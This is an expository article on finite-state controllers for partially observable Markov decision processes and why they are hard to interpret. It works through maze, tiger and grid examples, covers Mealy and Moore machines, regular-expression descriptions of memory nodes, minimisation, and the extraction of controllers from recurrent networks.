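# Why finite-state controllers are hard to read, and how to explain them

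## Finite-state controllers and how they run

A finite-state controller is a policy (a rule for choosing actions) with a small, fixed amount of memory. It consists of memory nodes, each with two tables. One gives an action for each observation the agent may make, and the other specifies when to move to another node. Researchers in planning, robotics and formal verification compute such controllers for agents that cannot observe their whole situation, such as a robot in a building full of identical corridors or a doctor who has only symptoms and test results.

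Anyone can draw a controller as a graph with one circle per node, and a graph of two or four circles looks easy to read. People disagree about whether the drawing explains what the agent does, and much of the disagreement depends on details of how a controller runs.

### Acting without seeing the state

The standard model here is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. At each moment the environment is in one of finitely many states. The agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state with a probability that depends only on the old state and the action, and the agent receives an observation. Several states may give the same observation. The agent aims to collect as much reward as it can, or to reach a target state with the highest possible probability.

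A small example is the cheese maze, an old benchmark that Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs Using Decision Trees*, use to illustrate their controllers:

```
 1 green    2 yellow    3 white    4 yellow    5 cyan
 6 blue                 7 blue                 8 blue
 9 blue                10 blue                11 blue
   trap                  cheese                  trap
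```

A mouse starts in a random blue cell and has to reach the cheese without entering a trap. Each colour stands for a wall pattern. The six blue cells are open above and below and have walls on either side. The mouse does not know the number of its cell. It perceives four wall variables, CanGoDown, CanGoLeft, CanGoRight and CanGoUp, and three others: whether it is in a trap, whether it has reached the cheese, and whether the maze has a mouse in it yet. An observation made up of separate named variables like these is called a factored observation.

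A mouse with no memory acts only on its present observation, so it must do the same thing in all six blue cells. If it goes down on blue, it ends in a trap whenever it starts in the left or right column. If it goes up on blue, it never gets the cheese, because the only way there leads down through blue cells. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, point out that a memoryless agent often does better by choosing at random, since this can break it out of a loop. In this maze, though, choosing randomly between up and down on blue would sometimes kill the mouse.

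The mouse can tell the blue cells apart by using its past. A mouse that has just come down from the white cell is in the middle column and should keep going down. So the right action depends on the history, the sequence of observations and actions so far, and in the worst case on all of it. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps, which is usually called the curse of history (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026, *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*). A policy that listed an action for each history would soon be too long to store, let alone read.

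### How much memory is enough

A short summary of the history often works as well as the whole history. Kaelbling and colleagues show this with the tiger problem. An agent faces two closed doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the reward door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point, and what it hears is correct 85 per cent of the time. After the agent opens either door, the tiger is randomly placed behind one of the doors and the game continues.

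The best policy is to listen until one side has a lead of two. If the agent opened with a lead of one, it would be right 85 per cent of the time and lose 6.5 points on average. With a lead of two, it is right about 97 per cent of the time and gains nearly 7 points on average. Ten rounds of listening have 1,024 possible outcomes, but the agent only has to remember the current lead, a whole number from −2 to 2, so five nodes are enough.

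When the reliability of hearing drops to 65 per cent, Kaelbling and colleagues found, the agent needs a lead of five before it should act, which takes a counter with eleven positions, from −5 to 5. The two versions of the problem have the same states, actions and observations and differ only in one probability, so the size of a problem is a poor guide to the size of its best controller. Kaelbling and colleagues knew of no bound on that size that could be calculated in advance.

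For some problems, no finite number of nodes is best. Suppose listening were free and the agent had to open just one door, with the sole aim of choosing correctly. A lead of three would make it right more than 99 per cent of the time, and a lead of four would make it right more often, but no lead would make it certain. Any controller could therefore be beaten by a larger one. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "limit-sure" for such goals, which an agent can reach with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

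No algorithm can approximate, for every POMDP, the highest achievable probability of reaching a target. Asadi and colleagues note that the problem stays undecidable even when the memory must be finite. Fixing the number of nodes in advance makes the search for the best deterministic controller finite. Finding that controller is still NP-complete, as Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inductive Synthesis of Finite-State Controllers for POMDPs*. The best controller of that size may fall short of the best policy overall, but in practice the loss is often small. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build their method on the premise that even challenging POMDPs often have a small controller with close to the optimal value.

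### The definition, and one step of a run

Formally, a finite-state controller is a tuple (N, n0, δ, γ). N is the finite set of nodes and n0 the node in which the controller starts. The action function γ gives an action for each node and observation. The transition function δ gives the next node. In the version that Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Finite-Memory Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, adopt, δ takes the current node, the current observation and the one that follows. A single step then goes like this:

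1. The agent, with its controller in node n, perceives the observation z.
2. It looks up the action γ(n, z) and carries it out.
3. The environment moves to a new state, and the agent perceives a new observation z′.
4. The controller moves to the node δ(n, z, z′), which may be the node it was already in.

Each node has an action table, which is its part of γ, and a transition table, which is its part of δ. While the controller stays in a node, the agent follows a memoryless policy, called that node's sub-policy. When the controller moves to another node, the agent switches to that node's sub-policy. The agent stores only the current node between steps.

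Besides saving memory, this simplicity makes a controller easier to evaluate. Given a model of the environment, an engineer can pair every state of the environment with every node of the controller. The controller fixes the action in each pair, so the pairs form a Markov chain, a system that moves at random with known probabilities, and standard software can compute the chance of success from it. Hudák and colleagues contrast this with recurrent neural networks, whose memory is a vector of real numbers. The value of such a network generally has to be estimated by simulation, so they train a network and then extract a controller they can check, which imitates the network.

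### The maze controller at work

The controller for the cheese maze has two nodes, n0 and n1. The table below shows the action tables of both nodes and the transition table of n0. A dash means the agent never has to act on that observation in that node.

| Observation | Cells | Open directions | Action in n0 | Action in n1 | From n0, seeing this next leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | 1 | down, right | – | right | n1 |
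| yellow | 2, 4 | left, right | left | right | n0 |
| white | 3 | down, left, right | – | down | n1 |
| cyan | 5 | down, left | left | – | n0 |
| blue | 6 to 11 | down, up | up | down | n0 |

Once the controller enters n1, it stays there. Before the mouse is in the maze, all seven variables are zero. For that observation, the action in n0 is INIT, which places the mouse in a random blue cell.

Say it lands in cell 9, at the bottom of the left column. The run goes as follows.

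| Cell | Observation | Node | Action | Next observation | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | blue | n0 | up | blue | n0 |
| 6 | blue | n0 | up | green | n1 |
| 1 | green | n1 | right | yellow | n1 |
| 2 | yellow | n1 | right | white | n1 |
| 3 | white | n1 | down | blue | n1 |
| 7 | blue | n1 | down | blue | n1 |
| 10 | blue | n1 | down | cheese | – |

The controller switches from n0 to n1 when the mouse reaches the green corner, before the mouse acts there. So n0 needs no action for green or white, because the controller is already in n1 by the time the mouse has to move from one of those cells.

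From cell 11, in the right column, the mouse stays in n0 as it goes up twice to the cyan corner and then left through yellow cell 4. At the white cell it switches out of n0 and goes down to the cheese. From cell 10, directly above the cheese, the mouse climbs to the white cell and comes back, taking five moves instead of one. It takes this detour because in n0 it cannot tell which column it is in, and one move down from cell 9 or 11 would be fatal.

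The mouse's action depends on the node only when it observes blue or yellow. On blue, it goes up in n0 and down in n1; on yellow, it goes left in n0 and right in n1. The runs show why. In n0, a blue cell could be any of the six blue cells, while in n1 it can only be cell 7 or cell 10, above the cheese. A yellow cell in n0 is always cell 4, because the mouse has come from the cyan corner, and in n1 it is always cell 2, because the mouse has come from the green corner. The nodes are labeled only with numbers and include none of this information.

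This machine follows the prose description by Azeem and colleagues, which differs from their transition table. In the table, the controller moves from n0 to n1 when the next observation is blue, so a mouse starting in an outer column would go straight down into the trap.

### Mealy and Moore machines

The maze controller is a Mealy machine, which means its action depends on both the node and the observation. In a Moore machine, the other common form, the action depends on the node alone. The tiger controller of Kaelbling and colleagues is a Moore machine. It listens at three of its nodes and opens a door at two, and the observation determines only which node comes next.

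A Moore machine usually needs more nodes, because each node has only one action. The maze policy uses five actions, counting INIT, so a Moore machine needs at least five nodes to carry it out, and five are enough. From the "up" node, blue leads back to "up", green to "right", cyan to "left" and white to "down". The "left" and "right" nodes loop back to themselves on yellow and lead to "down" on white, and "down" repeats until the agent reaches the cheese.

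*Finite-State Controllers Based on Mealy Machines for Centralized and Decentralized POMDPs* (Amato, Bonet and Zilberstein, 2010) shows that any Moore machine can be converted to a Mealy machine with the same number of nodes by assigning the same action to every observation in a node. Converting a Mealy machine to a Moore machine may multiply the number of nodes by the number of actions. The paper's simplest example is a policy with no memory, which needs one Mealy node. The paper gives the Moore equivalent one node per observation, but this is the worst case, because observations that share an action can share a node.

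The two forms can express the same behaviour, but their node counts are not comparable. The maze policy has two nodes in one form and five in the other, and the mouse takes the same path under both.

Mealy machines cannot act before they have an observation. Amato and colleagues work around this by adding an artificial start state with one sensible action and one observation. The INIT step of the maze serves the same purpose.

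### Which observations decide the next node

Controllers also differ in what their transition tables take as input. Andriushchenko and colleagues define the next node by the current node and the current observation, δ(n, z), as does *Learning Explainable and Better Performing Representations of POMDP Strategies* (Bork, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The agent uses the same observation to choose its action and update its memory. The version with two observations, δ(n, z, z′), is called "posterior-aware" because it also takes account of what the agent perceives after acting.

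The maze controller works in either version, and the mouse takes the same path through the maze. If the controller could use only the current observation, it would still be in n0 when the mouse reached the green corner. The action table of n0 would then need two more rows, "right" for green and "down" for white, and its transition table would send the controller to n1 after either action.

Azeem and colleagues state that the two versions are equally expressive and that the posterior-aware one often gives a more compact controller. They adopt it partly because existing tools export controllers in that form. But its transition tables can be larger. With k possible observations, a node's table has up to k² rows, compared with up to k in the first version. The maze doesn't need the extra rows because the current observation doesn't affect its transitions, so listing the next observations is enough.

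## What the diagram of a controller leaves out

The diagram of the maze controller is two circles joined by an arrow, with a loop on each circle. It is a great improvement on a list of every history with its action, which Bork and colleagues call "large and incomprehensible". They argue that a Mealy machine makes a policy easier for people to certify, maintain and modify. Azeem and colleagues object that the diagram does not show the whole policy. It leaves out four things.

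The diagram leaves out the purpose of each node. A circle stands for an entire action table, and the reader has to infer from its rows what the agent is trying to do while the controller stays there. This is easy in the maze, where each node has four rows, but Azeem and colleagues complain about tables so large that nobody can see the sub-policy's goal in them.

The diagram also hides why the controller switches nodes. Each arrow stands for the whole set of observations that move the controller from one node to another, written O(n, n′) in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026). For the arrow from n0 to n1 in the maze, the set contains only green and white. In a larger controller, it may contain thousands of observations with no obvious common feature. Azeem and colleagues consider this a worse problem than the hidden action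 tables, because transition tables are even larger and because researchers had already worked on making memoryless policies readable but had not done the same for transitions.

The diagram also doesn't show what the agent remembers. The agent behaves differently in n0 and n1 because of something in its past, but the circles are labeled only with numbers. Azeem and colleagues write that the current node tracks part of the observation history "implicitly". *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP policies* (Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, 2025) gives "abstract states" as the reason controllers are hard to read.

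Finally, the agent's behavior over time comes from several sub-policies following one another, and no single table shows it. For example, to find the mouse's detour from cell 10, a reader has to follow the two tables in order on a map of the maze.

The gap remains even when the tables are trivial. In another example from Azeem and colleagues, a robot starts in one of four cells of a 6 × 6 grid and can perceive only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. Its controller moves it one step south, three steps west, three steps south, and then east until it gets out. Each node holds a single direction, and the controller counts steps by passing from node to node. Three steps west are enough to reach the western edge from any starting cell, so the robot is then in the same column wherever it began. That is presumably why it goes west, but a node that contains only "west" doesn't show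 this.

### How many rows the drawing hides

If an observation consists of k yes/no variables, there are up to 2^k different observations, so each node's action table can have up to 2^k rows. If the next node depends on both the current and the next observation, each node's transition table can have up to 2^(2k) rows. The maze has seven variables, so each node can have up to 128 action rows and 16,384 transition rows. Each additional variable doubles the maximum number of action rows and quadruples the maximum number of transition rows.

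The controller uses only 12 of the 32,768 possible transition rows. The maze has just eight observations: the five colours, the trap, the cheese, and a blank one before the mouse enters the maze. Across all six starting cells, the mouse encounters seven pairs of current and next observations in n0 and five in n1, each using one row.

Larger controllers have the same kind of gap, but what remains is still far too much to read. One of Azeem and colleagues' benchmarks, "avoid (N=6, R=3)", has 3,300 observations, and its controller has nine nodes.

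| Rows, all nine nodes together | Possible | In the controller's tables |
|---|---|---|
| Action tables | 29,700 | 447 |
| Transition tables | 98,010,000 | 121,837 |

On average, each circle in the drawing stands for about 50 action rows and 13,500 transition rows. Some of the transition rows are probably never used too, because when the method that produced this controller adds a switch on some next observation, it can record that switch for every current observation, including any that never come just before that next one.

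In this controller the transition rows outnumber the action rows by more than 270 to one, which supports the first of Azeem and colleagues' two reasons. But the ratio depends on the form of the transition table. Azeem and colleagues also measured controllers learned with Bork and colleagues' method, in which the next node depends only on the current observation. The transition tables in those controllers are at most about a quarter larger than the action tables, and in the "hallway" benchmark both tables have 198 rows, so the argument from size is weak there. Switching is still harder to read than acting, because an action row ends in a word such as "up", while a transition row ends in the number of another node.

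### Two meanings of a node

Instead of using that number, we can describe a node by the histories that lead to it or by the behaviour that follows. Kraske and colleagues write the set of histories as H(n). The behaviour consists of the actions the agent will take from then on, for every possible sequence of further observations. Automata theory has the same pair of ideas. *Theory of Atomata* (2011) defines the left language of a state as the words that lead to it from the start, and the right language as the words that lead from it to acceptance.

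In the maze, n1's backward meaning is "the mouse has seen green or white", and n0's is "the mouse has seen neither". The forward meaning of n1 is "go right along the top row to the white cell, then down to the cheese". For n0 it is "go up to the top row, turn left at the cyan corner, and carry on as in n1 once you see green or white".

The backward meaning does not by itself explain why the mouse can safely go down on blue in n1. A mouse that saw the green corner and then went back down to cell 6 would also fit the description, since it has seen green, but following n1's table from there would lead it into the trap. No mouse under this controller goes back down from the green corner, because the action for green in n1 is "right". The histories that occur in a node therefore depend on the action tables, including the node's own. Under this controller there are only six ways into n1, one for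 each starting cell.

Nodes often don't match the agent's beliefs, which are a third candidate for what nodes mean. A belief is a probability distribution over the states of the environment, given the history. One node can cover several beliefs, since a mouse that enters n1 on green is certainly in cell 1 and a mouse that enters it on white is certainly in cell 3. An agent can also have the same belief twice and be in a different node each time, as *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) points out.

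### Writing the backward meaning down

In a deterministic controller, a regular expression can describe the set of histories that lead to a given node, and people can in principle read this formula without the machine. The node and the observation fix the action, so the sequence of observations is enough to identify a history. If we treat each observation as a letter and the given node as the accepting state, the controller becomes a finite automaton that accepts exactly the sequences leading to that node. (Where the next node depends on two observations, each pair can serve as a letter.) The set of sequences that a finite automaton accepts is a regular language, and every regular language has a regular expression.

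Regular expressions combine letters in three ways: one after the other, as alternatives (written +), or repeated any number of times, including none (written with a star). With the initials of the colours as letters, and leaving out the blank observation at the start, the expression for n1 is:

```
(b + c + y)* (g + w) (b + c + g + w + y)*
```

It stands for any number of observations other than green and white, then green or white, then anything.

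The tiger problem gives less friendly results. Take the node in which the agent has heard the tiger on the right once more than on the left since it last opened a door. If R and L stand for the two sounds, and the agent acts on a lead of two, the expression is short:

```
(LR + RL)* R
```

With less reliable hearing the agent waits for a lead of five. The node still has the same description in English, but the expression has to keep track of every lead the agent may pass through on the way:

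```
(R(R(R(RL)*L)*L)*L + L(L(L(LR)*R)*R)*R)* R (R(R(RL)*L)*L)*
```

The nested brackets follow a pattern that Gruber and Holzer (2014), in *From Finite Automata to Regular Expressions and Back*, use for a software buffer, where the count of waiting packets goes up and down by one. They also explain how expressions can become much longer than this. A standard way to convert an automaton is to eliminate its states one at a time. Eliminating state i means replacing every route from j to k through i with a sequence of three expressions, for getting from j to i, going round from i to i any number of times, and getting from i to k. This sequence is then combined with the old expression for getting from j to k without i. Each new expression thus contains up to four old ones, so the length can quadruple with each state eliminated. For n states and an alphabet of |Σ| letters, the total can reach |Σ|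 · 4^n.

A better order of elimination often gives a much shorter expression, but no method avoids exponential growth in every case. According to a theorem in Gruber and Holzer's survey, the expression for an n-state automaton needs a size of |Σ| · 2^Θ(n) in the worst case, even with an alphabet of only two letters. Ehrenfeucht and Zeiger showed in 1976 that, with larger alphabets, some n-state automata have no expression with fewer than 2^(n−1) letters, which is more than half a million for 20 states. *Regular expression length via arithmetic formula complexity* (2020) describes their example as the set of all walks in a complete graph, with an alphabet of n² letters. A controller would resemble it if every node could lead to every other and each transition had its own observation.

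Many controllers are simpler. The maze controller never returns to a node it has left, and for automata of that kind a bound in the same survey works out to |Σ| · n^O(log n), which grows much more slowly than an exponential. The theorem also applies only to regular expressions. English can describe the tiger node in a short phrase because it has words for counting. So a node whose regular expression is too long to read may still have a short description, but someone has to find the right concept first, and converting the controller to a regular expression does not supply it.

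### One policy, many machines

The same policy can have many controllers, and their nodes may group histories differently, so there may be no right concept to find for each node.

Some controllers differ only in how their memory nodes are numbered. A nine-node controller with a fixed starting node can be numbered in 8! = 40,320 ways. When Andriushchenko and colleagues add memory to a controller, their search space comes to include many pairs of controllers that have the same value and differ only in that two memory nodes have swapped roles. They restrict the search to remove these duplicates, so which node gets which role depends on a restriction chosen for computational convenience.

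Controllers can also have more nodes than they need. Minimisation removes the surplus by merging nodes that behave identically from then on. *A Report on Achieving Complete Regular-Expression Matching using Mealy Machines* (2022) states that the smallest machine is unique for Mealy machines with every row filled in. Merging takes account only of what happens after a node is reached, not of what led to it. *On the Use of Quasiorders in Formal Language Theory* (2020) states that no two states in a minimal automaton have the same right language, which is the set of words accepted from a state. Histories with nothing in common therefore share a node if the agent should do the same things after them. This is why n1 means "green or white". A mouse at the green corner and a mouse at the white cell are in different places, but the same table works for both.

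Most controllers for POMDPs leave some responses unspecified, so even the smallest machine may not be unique. Many sequences of observations can never occur, and Bork and colleagues mark these with a "don't-care" symbol, which lets their learning algorithm choose any response. If a sequence can occur but the original policy has no response for it, they mark it with a "don't-know" symbol and fill the gap using rules of thumb. The nodes in the resulting controller therefore depend partly on those rules.

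*Effective Reductions of Mealy Machines* (Renkin, Schlehuber-Caissier and colleagues, 2022) reduces a partly specified machine from seven states to three by grouping the old states, and the groups can be chosen in more than one way. In one valid grouping, state 4 joins states 2 and 5, and state 6 joins states 1 and 3. In another, states 4 and 6 each belong to all three groups. Finding a smallest machine is NP-complete for partly specified machines, whereas efficient algorithms exist for fully specified ones.

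The maze has a second solution too. The controller below also has two nodes, m0 and m1, and four action rows in each, counting INIT. It starts in m0, moves to m1 when the next observation is cyan or white, and stays there.

| Observation | n0 | n1 | m0 | m1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| green | – | right | right | – |
| yellow | left | right | right | left |
| white | – | down | – | down |
| cyan | left | – | – | left |
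| blue | up | down | up | down |

From each of the six starting cells, the mouse takes the same path under both controllers. But n1 means "the mouse has seen green or white", while m1 means "the mouse has seen cyan or white". The two controllers are the same size, and renumbering cannot turn one into the other.

Neither of the two concepts is essential to the policy. On yellow, the mouse needs to remember which corner it came from, and on blue, whether it has been through the white cell yet. It never needs both facts at the same time, so two nodes are enough, and each two-node machine combines the facts differently. The five-node Moore version separates them, with one node for going right and another for going down, and none of its nodes means "green or white".

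The choice between the two controllers makes no difference as long as the model of the maze is correct, but it can decide whether the mouse survives if a sensor fails. Say the mouse starts in cell 11, goes up to cell 8 and mistakes that blue cell for green. The first controller switches to n1, and the mouse tries to go right and bumps into the wall. It then sees blue correctly, goes down twice and ends in the trap. Under the second controller, the mouse bumps into the same wall, but the controller is still in m0, so the mouse goes up and later reaches the cheese. If the mouse instead mistakes cell 6 for cyan, it survives under the first controller and dies under the second. Sensors can degrade and their calibration can drift once a system is in use, so Kraske and colleagues calculate how far the real observation probabilities can move from the model before a controller's value falls below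 a chosen threshold.

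## The view that a small enough machine explains itself

Researchers who hold this view compare a controller with the alternatives, which are a long list of histories or the memory vectors of a recurrent network. A person can draw a machine of three or ten nodes, trace its runs by hand and compute its chance of success. Pajarinen (2020), in *Technical Report: The Policy Graph Improvement Algorithm*, counts "compact understandable policies" among the benefits of fixing a controller's size in advance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one state-machine policy as easy to interpret and modify. If this view is right, explaining a policy mostly means finding a small machine for it, and several good methods for that now exist.

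### Policy graphs

*Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) draws optimal policies as "policy graphs", which are Moore machines. One example is a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The agent can move left or right and perceives only whether it is at the goal. From the goal, its next move sends it to one of the other cells at random. The graph has three nodes, and its instructions fit on one line: go right twice and then left, stopping on reaching the goal, then go left and start again. A reader can check that this works from each of the other cells. An agent in the first cell reaches the goal on its second move, and an agent in the second cell on its first. An agent in the fourth cell bumps into the wall twice and then steps left onto the goal.

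These graphs are a by-product of solving the problem. A solver can work backwards, finding the best policy for an agent with one step left, then two steps, and so on. At each stage the possible beliefs fall into regions, and the agent follows one plan for all the beliefs in a region. In the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the regions and the arrows between them stopped changing once the agent had 56 steps left. They could then point the arrows from each stage back into the same stage to get a graph that the agent can follow forever. To get the five-node controller, they removed the nodes that an agent starting with no information never visits.

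The nodes of this controller are easy to label. Cassandra and colleagues describe the middle one as, roughly, "I've heard a tiger on my left as many times as on my right". Most of the graphs they computed had at most thirty nodes, and for their largest problem, which had 23 states and 11 observations, the graph had only four.

Atrash and Koenig (2001), in *Probabilistic Planning for Behavior-Based Robots*, built a system that let a robot's operator examine and edit such a graph. Their robot searches a building for hostages. At each doorway it can listen for terrorists, enter the room or move on. Half of the rooms contain terrorists. The microphone never gives a false alarm, but it misses terrorists 20 per cent of the time. The robot loses 5 points for listening and 50 for moving on. It gains 100 points for entering an empty room and loses 500 for entering an occupied one. In the best policy,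 which has five nodes, the robot enters after three silences and moves on as soon as it hears anything.

A reader can check by hand that three attempts is the right number, ignoring a small discount on later rewards. After two silences, the chance that the room is occupied is 1 in 26. A third attempt would detect the terrorists in 80 per cent of those cases and save 450 points each time. The average saving is about 14 points, which is more than the 5 points deducted for an attempt. A fourth attempt would save only about 3 points on average.

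Atrash and Koenig report that people typically write a plan in which the robot listens once. That plan loses 1,246 points on average, while the best plan earns 375. The operator can still improve the computed graph. In their example, the operator made the robot start by moving along the hallway, so that it could begin anywhere, not only at a doorway. This is good evidence that people can work with a graph of five nodes. It helped that Atrash and Koenig had left subtasks such as entering and leaving a room out of the planning problem, because otherwise each node would have needed an arrow for every combination of sensor readings.

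### Turning a recurrent network into a machine

Exact solvers work only on small problems, and researchers often train recurrent networks for larger ones. In *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018) suspected that many of these networks store a few discrete facts in their continuous memory. They developed a method to recover those facts as the nodes of a Moore machine.

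They start with a trained network that turns each observation, such as a frame of a video game, into a vector of features. The network combines the features with its memory vector to produce a new memory vector, which it uses to choose an action. Since both vectors consist of real numbers, the memory may never be exactly the same twice.

Koul and colleagues then train two small networks, which they call quantised bottleneck networks, one for the memory vectors and one for the features. Each is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a vector into a short code and reconstructs the vector from the code. Here every number in the code must be −1, 0 or 1. The encoder gets these values by applying the following function to each number x and rounding the result:

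```
φ(x) = 1.5 tanh(x) + 0.5 tanh(−3x)
```

The more usual function, tanh(x), is steepest at zero, so the encoder would have trouble producing a 0. The slope of φ at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which makes 0 easier to produce. For example, an input of 0.3 gives 0.29 under tanh and 0.08 under φ. Rounding also makes training difficult, because training relies on slopes and the slope of the rounding function is zero almost everywhere. Koul and colleagues therefore use a "straight-through" estimate, calculating slopes during training as if rounding left the number unchanged.

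They train both autoencoders on vectors recorded while the original network plays, adding some random moves in the video games to cover more situations. They then insert the autoencoders into the network, so that memory and features have to pass through the codes. Perfect reconstructions would leave the agent's behavior unchanged, but in practice small errors add up, and the combined network sometimes needs fine-tuning on the recorded play. Fine-tuning trains it to match the original network's probabilities for all actions, which proved much more stable than copying only the chosen action.

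The agent's memory is now finite. A code of 64 numbers, each with three possible values, allows 3^64 combinations, or about 3 × 10^30, but the network used fewer than 400 of them in the game Pong. To build the machine, Koul and colleagues run the network and record the old memory code, the feature code, the new memory code and the action at every step. Each memory code that occurs becomes a node, and each feature code becomes an observation symbol. They use these records to fill in a transition table with one row per node and one column per symbol. They took this indirect route because they had been unable to train good networks with discrete memory from scratch on these games.

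### Minimisation on a small machine

Many of the nodes are duplicates, which minimisation merges. To see how it works, suppose that a network trained on the tiger problem had produced this invented machine, with seven nodes and the observation symbols a, b and c:

| Node | Action | Next node on a | Next node on b | Next node on c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | listen | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 2 | listen | 5 | 5 | 4 |
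| 3 | listen | 4 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | listen | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | open right | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | open left | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | listen | 5 | 5 | 1 |

No two rows are the same, so comparing rows directly would merge nothing. Nodes 1 and 4 are duplicates if 2 and 7 are, and 2 and 7 are duplicates if 1 and 4 are. A common procedure gets around this circle by assuming that nodes are the same until it finds a difference:

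1. Group the nodes by action. This gives {1, 2, 3, 4, 7}, {5} and {6}.
2. Within each group, compare which groups the symbols lead to. From nodes 2 and 7, a and b lead to {5}. From node 3, c leads to {6}. From nodes 1 and 4, every symbol leads to a listening node. The first group therefore splits into {1, 4}, {2, 7} and {3}.
3. Repeat with the new groups. From both 1 and 4, a and b lead to {2, 7} and c leads to {3}. From both 2 and 7, a and b lead to {5} and c leads to {1, 4}. Nothing splits, so the procedure stops.

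Each group becomes one node, which leaves five. Koul and colleagues also merge observation symbols that have the same effect in every node. Symbols a and b now lead to the same node from every node, so they become a single symbol, "heard on the left". Symbol c is "heard on the right". The result is the familiar tiger controller.

A table built from recorded runs usually has gaps as well, which a minimisation method may fill in whatever way allows more merging.

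### What the extracted machines revealed

Koul and colleagues first tested their method on problems with known answers. In each, the environment is always in one of four hidden modes, and the agent has to choose the action that belongs to the current mode. In "Amnesia", every observation reveals the mode, so the agent doesn't need memory. In "Blind", observations reveal nothing, but the modes follow a fixed sequence that the agent can count through. In "Tracker", an observation reveals the mode only when that mode begins, so the agent has to remember it and count the steps until the next one.

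The smallest correct machines have 4 nodes and 4 symbols for Amnesia, 10 nodes and 1 symbol for Blind, and 10 nodes and 4 symbols for Tracker. Koul and colleagues tried four code sizes on each problem and recovered exactly these machines in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception was Tracker with the shortest codes, where the machine had 50 nodes and was right 98 per cent of the time.

A slightly inaccurate copy can thus be much larger than an exact one. In another of their tasks, which shows this more clearly, the agent reads a string of 0s and 1s and must accept it if it contains an even number of each. The smallest correct machine has four nodes, and the method found it when the memory code had 16 numbers. With 8 numbers, the copy was 96 per cent accurate but still had 115 nodes after minimisation. If an extracted machine is very small and performs as well as the network, that is some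 evidence that the network stored a few discrete facts.

For the six Atari games, nobody knew what the machines would look like. The ranges below cover four combinations of code sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | Nodes before merging | Nodes after | Symbols after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
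| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

In the three-node Pong machine, the current symbol alone determines the next node. The agent reacts only to the current frame, so the policy would have a single node if written as a Mealy machine.

The Freeway and Bowling machines have only one observation symbol, so the agent ignores the screen. It always goes up in Freeway, and in Bowling it plays a fixed opening and then repeats a fixed loop of actions. Koul and colleagues used deterministic versions of the games, which is probably why ignoring the screen works so well.

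The Bowling result is their paper's best argument for the view. They point out that someone watching the agent play would not easily notice that it ignores the screen, whereas anyone can see this from a machine with one symbol. Seeing it doesn't require interpreting the individual nodes.

The extracted machines did less well in Breakout and Space Invaders. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button to continue after clearing the first board. The extracted machine never presses it, so the game times out. Koul and colleagues attribute the lower scores in both games to poor reconstruction of rare situations. A reader who studied the Breakout machine would therefore be misled about what the original network does after clearing the first board.

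The other limit they admit concerns the observation symbols. Each one stands for a code that the autoencoder made up, and nobody has said what the frames behind it have in common. A Boxing machine with 14 nodes and 119 symbols has up to 1,666 transitions, each labelled with one of these codes. Koul and colleagues did not attempt a full analysis of what the nodes and symbols mean in any of the games, and they left this to future visualisation tools. (Critics of the view also object that minimisation can merge situations that a person would want to keep apart.)

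### Learning a controller by asking questions

Bork and colleagues start with an existing strategy in some unwieldy form and treat it as a black box. Their method adapts L*, a classic algorithm for learning automata, and uses two kinds of query. An output query returns the action the strategy takes after a given sequence of observations. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed controller agrees with the strategy everywhere and, if it doesn't, returns a sequence on which they differ.

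Their running example is a robot in a grid of four cells:

```
 cell 0: b      cell 1: y
 cell 2: b      cell 3: goal
```

The robot starts in a random cell and cannot tell cell 0 from cell 2, because both give the observation b. Each move fails half the time, leaving the robot where it was. An artificial first observation, i, triggers the action "start", which places the robot in the grid. The strategy has three entries: "start" after i, "right" after i b, and "down" after i y.

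The learner arranges its output queries in a table. Each entry is the action the strategy takes after the row's sequence followed by the column's observation. The "don't care" symbol, †, marks sequences that the strategy does not list.

| Sequence so far | i | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | start | † | † |
| i | † | right | down |
| b | † | † | † |
| y | † | † | † |

Sequences with different rows need different nodes for now. The learner begins with one node, for the empty sequence, and checks whether each one-observation sequence matches it. The row for i doesn't, so it becomes a second node. The row for b becomes a third, and y has the same row as b. Adding another observation to any of these sequences gives only rows of don't-cares, which match the third node. The learner now has a complete controller and makes an equivalence query. All three entries of the strategy agree with it,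 so the learning phase ends.

In the final step, the learner uses the don't-cares to merge nodes. Wherever one of the three rows has an action, the others have †, so the rows never contradict each other and the learner merges them into a single node. In that node, the robot starts on i, goes right on b and goes down on y. This works from every cell, and the robot needs no memory.

The merging also determines what the robot does in a case the strategy doesn't cover. If the robot's first move right fails, it observes b again, and the strategy has no entry for i b b. The learned controller sends it right again, which is sensible here.

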